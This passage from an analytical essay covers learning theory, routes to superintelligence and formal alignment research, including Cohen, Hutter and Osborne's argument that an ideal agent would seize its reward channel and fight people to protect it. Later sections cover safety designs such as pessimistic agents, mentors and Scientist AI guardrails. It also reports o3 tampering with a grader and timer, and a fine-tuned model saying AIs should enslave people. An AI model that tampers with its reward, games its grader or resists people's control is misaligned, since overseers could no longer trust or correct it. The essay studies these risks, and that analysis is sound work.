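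This is strong evidence that machines can find learning rules that people haven't. The discovered rule is not a general theory of learning, because it is a neural network and nobody has shown that it is the best possible rule. People also chose much of the framework, including gradient descent and the requirement that the agent estimate the value of its actions. The method can improve a rule within that framework but would not replace the framework with a completely different one. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine could in principle replace its framework, but only after proving that the change would help, whereas this method needs only a higher score to change a rule. Kahn reports that Oh now runs reinforcement learning at Ineffable and suggests that the company will automate some of its research. If so, Ineffable, which hopes to find a law of intelligence, may reach its goal by having a machine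 search for the algorithm.

AI can also take over choosing which experiments to run. Researchers in the NanoGPT speedrun spent much of their time on ideas that failed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measures the ability to choose experiments separately from programming skill. A person or a model designs experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research and draws conclusions from the results, while the same coding agent runs the experiments for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. Models' efficiency on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which is about a 16-fold increase per year.

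Eight tasks is a small sample, and test problems probably have clearer goals than the search for a new kind of learner. But the result is hard to dismiss because the comparison is with the best expert on each task. A model with good judgement about experiments would speed up both small improvements and the search for a large one.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings by the company's own models, so the exact figure deserves some caution. It also doesn't measure how much faster the research went. If that work had previously taken 26% of the researchers' time and now took none, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, because the remaining work would still take as long as before, though AI helps with much of that too. The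 rapid rise between February and August is more informative than the August figure itself.

### Which routes need a theory

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence. They use "AGI" to mean an AI about as capable as a typical person on most mental tasks. Developers could scale up present methods, find a new paradigm, combine many AIs into a larger organization, or use AI to improve AI. The routes can run in parallel, and progress on one may help the others.

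Scaling needs the least theory. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, spending on computation grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. Together, these multiply effective computation by about 11 a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. At 10 times a year, effective computation would grow ten billion times in ten years. If only the cost of computation fell, by a factor of four a year, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years. This growth may not last, because of limits on energy, chips, money or training data, and nobody knows how much ability each further increase would bring.

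A large organization of AIs might also become superintelligent without a new learning principle, since enough fast copies of a human-level system could together count as a superintelligence. It is unclear how much the copies would gain from working together. Human organizations gain a lot from specialists who know different things, whereas today's groups of AIs mostly gain from doing more work at once. A theory of organizations might be more useful for this route than a theory of learning.

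AI can improve itself in several ways. It can write better code and designs for its successors, as in the experiments on learning rules. It can produce data for them to learn from, as AlphaZero did with its own games. Or it can divide work among specialists and use the savings to add more of them. None of this requires anyone to understand why a change works. Whether it leads to an explosion depends on something like Yudkowsky's k, which we can't estimate from any earlier case. Research also tends to get harder. Keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If effective computation grows tenfold a year, the number of AI researchers that a company can run at the same cost would grow 18-fold in about 15 months, but they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

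A theory could matter most if superintelligence comes through a new paradigm, but that route is also the hardest to forecast. Genewein and colleagues expect researchers to pursue it more seriously if present methods reach a ceiling. One possible ceiling is what they call the abstraction barrier. They think a modern language model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only pre-Newtonian science in it, would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. If AI can only recombine concepts people have already formed, it will need some way to form new ones from raw observation. Silver's superlearner is an attempt at this.

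Present methods have already achieved a great deal without a general theory of learning. In 2026, AI proved that the forced Navier–Stokes equations can break down and, as Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. These results make it much less safe to assume that present methods are near a ceiling, though they don't show that a model could invent the concept of force, because mathematicians had stated the problems in advance.

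A theory might be most useful for measuring progress. Self-improvement needs a test that can distinguish a better learner from a worse one. Winning games provides such a test in Go, and checking proofs provides one in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues regard testing general ability beyond the human level as an unsolved problem that could stall self-improvement or make it go wrong. Legg and Hutter's measure can't serve as the test because it is uncomputable, so developers rely on collections of tasks that people can score. A system can get better at those tasks without getting better at anything else.

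## What an ideal theory gives alignment, and what it leaves out

Alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people intend. Even with a perfect test of general ability, developers wouldn't know what a very capable system would try to do. Some researchers think theory matters more for alignment than for capability, because developers can't rely on trial and error if they never get to correct a mistake.

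### Solving the problem with unlimited computation first

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have often studied agents that no computer could run. *Unbounded analysis*, a page on the Alignment Forum, defends this method with the history of chess machines. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a person must be hiding inside the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. He was right, but part of his argument was that no machine could play chess, because the position doesn't dictate a player's next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly, given enough time, by searching every legal sequence of moves. It took 47 more years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat the world champion, but Shannon already understood what a chess program has to do, which Poe had not.

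If we can't solve a problem with unlimited computation, we can't solve it on a real computer either. Nobody knows how to write a program that would reliably do what people want, even on an infinitely fast machine, so solving alignment must require more than faster computers and better approximations.

One risk of this method is that nobody can run the code, so mistakes take longer to find. Another is that a theorist can make an assumption that removes the problem. For example, if an agent wants to build a successor that shares its goals, the theorist might assume the agent can simulate the successor exactly and check what it would do. But an exact simulator has to be larger than what it simulates, so each generation would be weaker than the last. The theorist should instead ask how an agent could trust a successor whose actions it can't predict one by one. A theorist can also easily obscure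 an unsolved problem by representing it with a symbol, such as a term for "the expected loss from damage to the agent's own hardware", without saying how to calculate it.

The formula for Hutter's AIXI leaves nothing undefined, so AIXI passes the test that Poe's argument failed. *Unbounded analysis* calls AIXI a watershed for alignment because it let people point out, for the first time, exactly how a fully specified agent would go wrong.

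### Is intelligence like momentum or like fitness?

In 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, questioned the outlook behind this work, calling it "realism about rationality". He suspected that intelligence is more like evolutionary fitness than momentum. Both are useful concepts, but physicists can define momentum in a short equation, whereas to work out an organism's fitness one needs to know practically everything about the organism and its surroundings. Ngo didn't count AIXI as a counterexample, because he thought a brute-force definition explains intelligence no better than fundamental physics explains biology.

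*Plausible cases for HRAD work* summarizes the long argument that followed (HRAD, or "highly reliable agent designs", is MIRI's name for its research). Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, argued that people can build many layers of ideas only on a theory that almost never fails. For example, a programmer who adds two numbers in Python doesn't have to think about the circuits underneath. People can use a vaguer theory, such as one in economics, for things directly related to it but not for things several steps away, and Shah saw at least two steps between MIRI's theories and an advanced AI. If a conclusion has a 70% chance of surviving each step, its chance of surviving two steps is about 49%, and five steps about 17%.

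Abram Demski, then at MIRI, replied that his work didn't require rationality to be like momentum. Biologists gain a great deal from the theory of evolution even though they can't calculate most organisms' fitness. He also thought a good argument for safety needs a few assumptions that are each very likely, rather than precise predictions of everything the system will do. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, pointed out that a general theory can be much simpler than any of its instances, as a theory of planets is simpler than a description of the Earth. Brains and neural networks may therefore be messy even if a clean theory describes what they approximate.

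Daniel Dewey had raised a more practical objection: AIXI and Solomonoff induction are very close to this kind of research, and they don't seem to have helped with real AI systems. This seems the best of the objections, though it is weaker now that experiments link ordinary networks to Solomonoff's predictor. Nobody has yet used AIXI to make a deployed model safer. Ngo later wrote that he had come to hold a view very close to the one he had criticized.

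The argument was still going in 2025, when Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* described the field as neither really mathematics nor really science. One reader complained that the field persistently failed to make testable predictions about current or near-future systems. Another replied that Alan Turing worked out the theory of computation in 1936 without experiments, and that people later used it to build computers. Turing's work is a good example, but a single famous success doesn't show how often such work produces nothing useful.

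### Why an ideal agent would seize its reward

The clearest practical lesson from the ideal agent is that its rewards can fit more than one hypothesis about what produces them. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) uses the example of a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The designers want the agent to learn that improving the world brings reward, but its experience fits equally well with the hypothesis that reward is whatever number the camera reads.

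The agent can test this by holding a card marked "1" in front of the camera. Suppose that helpful work earns 0.8 per step and that the agent plans 1,000 steps ahead. If the camera hypothesis is true, the card gains 0.2 on each step, or 200 in total. If it is false, the agent wastes one step and loses at most 0.8. Let w be the weight on the camera hypothesis. The test is worthwhile if

$$200\,w>0.8\,(1-w)$$

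so w needs to be only about 0.4%. The reward does in fact arrive through the camera, so the test succeeds. The agent may conclude that what pleased its designers was the sending of the reward, and nothing it observes could prove that wrong.

Cohen and colleagues need six assumptions to get from here to a catastrophe:

- The agent thinks of hypotheses at least as well as people do.
- It plans sensibly under uncertainty and understands the value of learning.
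- It has no strong inductive bias against the camera hypothesis.
- The test is cheap.
- With a rich enough choice of actions, the agent can probably do anything that we can't rule out by theoretical argument.
- It would probably beat weaker opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four give the agent a reason to interfere with its reward. The other two make the interference dangerous, because people would try to stop it. An agent with a card in front of the camera also has a reason to keep it there, and spending a little more energy on protecting the card always makes success slightly more likely. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, such an agent would outcompete people for resources like energy and leave them none for growing food.

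Cohen later argued, in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, that the probability of a catastrophe of this kind is above 35%. He based the figure on his own credences in different futures and in each assumption. For comparison, six independent assumptions would each need a probability of about 84% for the probability that all six hold to be 35%. Anyone who doubts even one of them will get a much lower number.

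Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, had objected earlier in 2022 to the idea that trained agents pursue reward at all. In ordinary reinforcement learning, reward is a number that the training procedure uses to strengthen whatever computations came before it. The network may never come to aim for reward. A reader of Cohen's essay compared this to a monk who realizes that narcotics would feel wonderful and refuses them because they would change what he cares about. Cohen answered that if an agent keeps refining its idea of success by watching what gets rewarded, and then pursues success, it is in effect pursuing reward, whatever its reason.

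Turner's objection applies to networks but not to AIXI, which has reward written into its formula. How closely training makes a network resemble AIXI is an open question. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) is a recent example of philosophers' doubts about formal arguments of this general kind. The tampering argument seems sound for the agent it describes, but nobody knows how to check its third assumption in a trained model.

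Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem and their concerns about each. One way is to make the agent short-sighted. If the agent in the example cares only about the next step, the card gains at most 0.2, and the test is worthwhile only if w is above 80%. But an agent that can't look ahead can't do most of the work people want from an advanced AI.

### Could other agents manipulate the universal prior?

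In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that even a Solomonoff predictor with no goals might be dangerous. Some of the short programs among its hypotheses simulate whole universes. Intelligent beings might evolve in one of these and work out that predictors elsewhere use the universal prior. They could then manipulate the output of the program simulating them so that it matches another world's data for a long time, then deviates when a false prediction would benefit them.

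The simulated beings' hypothesis could have more weight than the true one. Suppose, using invented lengths, that specifying our world's physics takes 300 bits and picking out the data from one particular camera takes another 200, so the true hypothesis takes 500 bits. Suppose the simulated beings' physics also takes 300 bits. They can put their message somewhere that might take only 50 bits to describe. They would also aim only at predictors whose forecasts matter a lot, so naming the target might take 50 more. Their hypothesis then takes 400 bits, so before any data it has 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the true one. The data don't reduce that lead as long as the beings predict correctly.

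Solomonoff's error bound still holds. If the true hypothesis is 500 bits long, the total squared error can't exceed about 173, and a hypothesis that makes a false prediction with certainty drops out as soon as that prediction fails. But the bound doesn't limit when the errors occur, and a single false prediction, such as one about the safety of a new virus, could cause serious harm.

The threat looks smaller if the prior accounts for computing time. A speed prior, which penalizes long running times, adds about 200 bits to the penalty for a simulation of 10⁶⁰ steps. That would remove the simulated beings' advantage over a statistical model of the camera that runs quickly, although it would also rule out an accurate simulation of our own physics. The advantage also depends on the choice of universal computer. A prior that can read everything the learner already has, like the one Ebtekar and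 colleagues propose, should reduce the number of bits needed to specify our camera's location, though nobody has proved that it helps the accurate hypothesis more than its rivals. Finally, no computer can run the exact predictor, so the beings would be trying to influence something that nobody will build.

Christiano considers the argument possibly correct rather than likely correct for the advanced systems people will actually build, which seems about right. The argument is still a useful warning about the ideal, because it shows that a predictor can have an excellent guarantee on total error and still be unsafe to rely on for one important decision.

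### Agents that respect precedent

Some designs try to remove these dangers from the ideal agent itself. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) make the agent plan for the worst case among its most heavily weighted models of the world. The agent selects models in order of weight, highest first, until they cover more than a fixed share β of the total. It then chooses the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest.

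Suppose β is 0.95 and three models have weights of 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04. The agent considers only the first two. If a bold plan is worth 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, and a cautious plan is worth 0.6 in both, the agent chooses the cautious plan. An ordinary Bayesian agent would choose the bold one, whatever the third model predicted.

Such an agent would hardly explore, so it has a mentor, who may be a person or a program known to be safe. At each step, the agent samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor choose the next action if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help falls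 to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if heads earns 1 and tails earns ½, and the mentor tosses a fair coin, the agent learns to choose heads more often.

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Let E be such an event, and consider a model that agrees with the true environment until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. While E hasn't happened, the data can't count against this model. If β is close enough to 1, the model stays among those the agent considers, so causing E always looks worthless. The probability that the agent never causes E before the mentor does is at least

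$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where w(μ) is the weight of the true environment and $c_E$ is the weight of the "disaster" model relative to it. Nobody needs to describe E or even recognize it. That is very attractive, since people can't list every disaster in advance.

The guarantee holds only if the agent is extremely pessimistic. If w(μ) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and $c_E$ is 2⁻²⁰, 99% safety requires 1 − β to be about 10⁻³⁸. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting a mentor choose the actions for a long period first can raise the weight of the true environment. If that weight reaches ½, then 1 − β can be about five billionths. But they give no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind.

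### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect more simply. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. It normally maximizes expected reward, like AIXI, but it hands control to a mentor whenever the expected value of its best plan falls to −1 or below. If L is 1,000, the mentor takes over once the agent sees about a 0.2% chance that even its best plan will lead to rewards of −1,000 from then on.

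The agent considers such disasters because a universal prior includes every computable kind of trap. An event E that takes K(E) bits to describe could be the trigger for endless punishment, and a world with that trigger has roughly 2^(−K(E)) times the weight of the same world without it. The "hell" hypotheses that made AIXI obey a bad prior now make the agent careful. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that if

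$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a certain constant C, the optimizing part of the agent never causes E before a mentor has done so. An event becomes less novel each time it happens, because a program that singles out the present moment has to specify "the 38th time" instead of "the first time". For example, if K(E) + C is 20 and L is 2³⁰, the theorem keeps the optimizing part from causing E until it has happened at least 37 times.

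The agent also explores by following a mentor at random times. With a discount of 10% per step, it has a 1% chance of starting a period of following the mentor at step one million. Each period lasts about 23 steps, so the mentor is in charge roughly 19% of the time. By step one billion, that share falls to about 3%. In the long run, the agent matches or beats the best mentor on almost all steps. Cohen and Hutter's earlier agent had no such rate of convergence.

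Under these formulas, a guarantee that covers complicated disasters currently comes with almost no guarantee that the agent will be useful. With one mentor, a true environment that takes 1,000 bits to specify, and L set to 1,000, the limit on the agent's total shortfall rules nothing out until the agent has taken about 2 × 10²⁸ steps. To guard against an event that takes 100 bits to describe, L must be at least 10³⁰, which makes the wait far longer. These are upper limits, and the agent might learn much faster in practice.

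Ebtekar and Cohen discuss other limits. The agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it would also avoid a simple, beneficial result that no mentor could achieve. The mentors must never cause the disaster themselves, even when they take over in the middle of someone else's plan. The agent might also build a successor without its restrictions, and a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor. The agent is also impossible to compute. If neural networks do approximate Solomonoff induction, developers might train a network to be pessimistic in this way, but that needs experiments.

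### Utilities other than reward

If maximizing reward is the problem, a designer could give the agent a different goal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalizes AIXI so that the designer can assign a value, or utility, to each possible history of actions and observations.

It then matters that the universal prior's probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop printing. The missing probability could mean that the agent dies, or only that the hypothesis has nothing more to predict. In one of their examples, the agent gets a reward equal to its action, 1 or 2, but each choice of 2 ends the interaction half the time. Each step counts half as much as the one before, starting at ½. Always choosing 1 is worth 1 in total, and always choosing 2 is worth

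$$2\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{64}+\cdots\right)=\tfrac23$$

This treats the lost future as worth zero. If ordinary life brought negative rewards, zero would be an improvement, and the agent would seek its own death. Wyeth and Hutter think it is just as natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance. They value a plan by its worst case over all the ways of assigning it. With non-negative rewards, this gives AIXI's usual values. They proved that a best policy exists for any continuous utility function, and that the worst-case version is slightly easier to approximate by computer.

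This removes one obstacle to building an agent with a goal its designer chooses, but someone still has to specify that goal. The utility also depends only on what the agent does and observes, so an agent that wants to observe a clean room could still put a picture of one in front of its camera.

### Scientist AI

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system without goals. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories. The system would give probabilities and take no actions of its own. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

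In 2024 Bengio, Cohen and others had worked out a cautious rule for such a guardrail. For a proposed action, find the theory with the highest product of its weight and the probability of harm it predicts. Call it $\tilde h$, let $h^*$ be the true theory, and let D be the data. Then by definition

$$P(h^*\mid D)\,P(\text{harm}\mid h^*)\;\le\;P(\tilde h\mid D)\,P(\text{harm}\mid\tilde h)$$

Once the true theory has the highest weight, the real risk can't be greater than the risk that $\tilde h$ predicts. Suppose the true theory has a weight of 0.6 and predicts harm with probability 1%, while a false one has a weight of 0.3 and predicts 50%. Multiplying each theory's weight by its predicted probability of harm gives 0.006 for the true theory and 0.15 for the false one, so the guardrail uses the false theory's prediction of 50% and blocks an action that is fairly safe.

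The guarantee requires the true theory to be among the candidates and to have the most weight, and a neural network would only approximate each theory's weight. That approximation could fail in the rare situations where a guardrail matters. People can also turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would achieve some goal and then taking that action. Removing the goal from the machine is progress on reward tampering, but people are still responsible for what they build around the machine.

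### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Nearly all these guarantees are for agents that no computer can run, and they hold only if the agent's list of possible environments includes the one it is in. In 2018, Kosoy set out a learning-theoretic agenda that seeks guarantees without either restriction. She wants to prove limits on the regret of agents that run in a reasonable time, much as Valiant did for learning from examples, and then extend the proofs to agents that learn what a person wants.

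Her early work also used a mentor. Cohen and Hutter cite her 2019 bound on regret for an agent that faces traps but can consult an expert and has a finite list of models that includes the true one. A finite list is a strong restriction, but it let her show how well the agent does after a given time, which Cohen and Hutter's theorems about general environments don't show.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel from 2020, deals with environments too complicated for the agent to model in full. A hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. Formally, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case over the set.

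Suppose a device outputs 0s and 1s, and an agent can either guess each symbol or pass. Even-numbered symbols are always 0, while odd-numbered symbols follow a rule far too complex for the agent. A correct guess earns 1, a wrong guess earns nothing, and passing earns 0.6. An ordinary Bayesian agent must assign probabilities to every symbol, and its usual guarantee doesn't apply if all its hypotheses are wrong about the odd ones. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold the hypothesis "even symbols are 0" without predicting the odd ones. It guesses 0 on even turns and passes on odd turns, where random guessing would guarantee an average of only 0.5. It therefore earns 1.6 for every two symbols, whatever the odd ones are. If the odd symbols have a pattern it could have learned, it gives up the chance to earn 2 unless it also has a hypothesis that describes the pattern.

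This is promising for embedded agents, which can never describe their world completely. The same mathematics has begun to appear in research on AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter interpret an incomplete predictor as a set of possible distributions, and Ebtekar and Cohen note that one version of the Golden Handcuffs is a worst-case value of this kind.

In 2025 Appel and Kosoy published theorems that bound regret for a broad family of decision problems with such hypotheses. These results are still a long way from an efficient agent for general environments, and further from one that works out people's values. As of 2026, the agenda is best regarded as a serious attempt at a bounded theory, but its main results don't yet apply to the systems developers build.

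### What carries over to trained models

A trained model has no line of code that specifies its goal. The reward is part of the training procedure, and the goal the model pursues afterwards depends on the parameters that training produced. Before applying a theorem that assumes "the agent maximizes reward" to a trained model, we therefore need to show that the model does maximize reward.

Reward tampering occurs in practice. In 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3, when asked to write a fast program, had sometimes found the right answer in the grading software's memory, returned it, and interfered with the timer. We would expect this from the argument about the camera. But it shows only that o3 exploited this grader. It isn't evidence that o3 had a general wish for reward, much less that it would fight people for energy to protect its reward.

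Kosoy has proposed a definition of an agent's goal that could help close the gap. It measures how well a goal fits an agent by how rarely a random policy would achieve that goal as well as the agent does. If only one policy in 1,024 does as well, the goal scores 10 bits. Subtracting the length of the goal's description, say 4 bits, leaves a final score of 6. The agent's goal is the one with the highest final score. Without the subtraction, "do exactly what this agent does" would fit every agent. The definition is sensible, but nobody can calculate the score for a large network. The definition also assumes that the network has one goal, when it may have a collection of habits that apply in different situations.

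An explanatory theory might help more directly by predicting which tendencies training will instil. Suppose "help the user" and "get high marks from the grader" fit all of a model's training equally well. If the network's inductive bias worked like the universal prior, it would favour whichever tendency took fewer bits to encode, and a 10-bit difference would make the odds about 1,000 to 1. The bias could therefore determine whether the model is safe, but nobody can yet measure how many bits either tendency takes. People who argue from simplicity that training will or won't produce a schemer are guessing at these numbers.

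A good theory of learning would have predicted both results of a 2025 experiment beforehand. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators or said that AIs should enslave people. It gave answers of this kind about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. When the training requests explained that the flawed code was for a security class, the effect disappeared. Researchers have since offered explanations, for example that it is easier for a network to become generally malicious than to become malicious only about code.

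Singular learning theory may eventually allow such comparisons, since it measures how much room each kind of solution takes up among a network's possible settings. But we can't tell from a solution's complexity whether it is honest. Learning mechanics also puts typical behaviour ahead of worst-case guarantees, which is reasonable for physics and for saving computation. In alignment, though, the behaviour that matters most may occur once in a million conversations, and a theory that predicts average behaviour almost perfectly could still miss it.

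### If a theory arrived suddenly

A breakthrough's effect on safety would depend on the kind of theory. A better ideal theory might settle questions about tampering or successors, and it would probably do little for capabilities because nobody could run the agent it describes. A better explanatory theory would help developers predict the results of training, but it would also help them train stronger models. Demski accepted that understanding good enough to align AI could also speed up capabilities progress.

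A practical bounded theory would be the most valuable kind and probably the most dangerous. Developers could specify an agent's beliefs and goal separately, which would make the agent far easier to inspect and limit. They might then be able to build designs like the Golden Handcuffs. But the agent would also be much more like the one in Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument, because it would have an explicit reward and be very good at getting more of it. If Byrnes is right that a simple core could lead to superintelligence within two years, developers would have little time to find out which goal was safe to specify.

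A new learning method might also remove safety measures that depend on the current one. Current language models learn much of their behaviour from human text and often reason in words that people can read. An agent that learned everything from its own experience might do neither, and tests designed for language models might reveal little about it. Developers who found such a method would be safer if they had already studied a goal, a mentor or a guardrail in the ideal case, even with constants too large to be practical. Otherwise, they would have to start working on alignment after solving capability.
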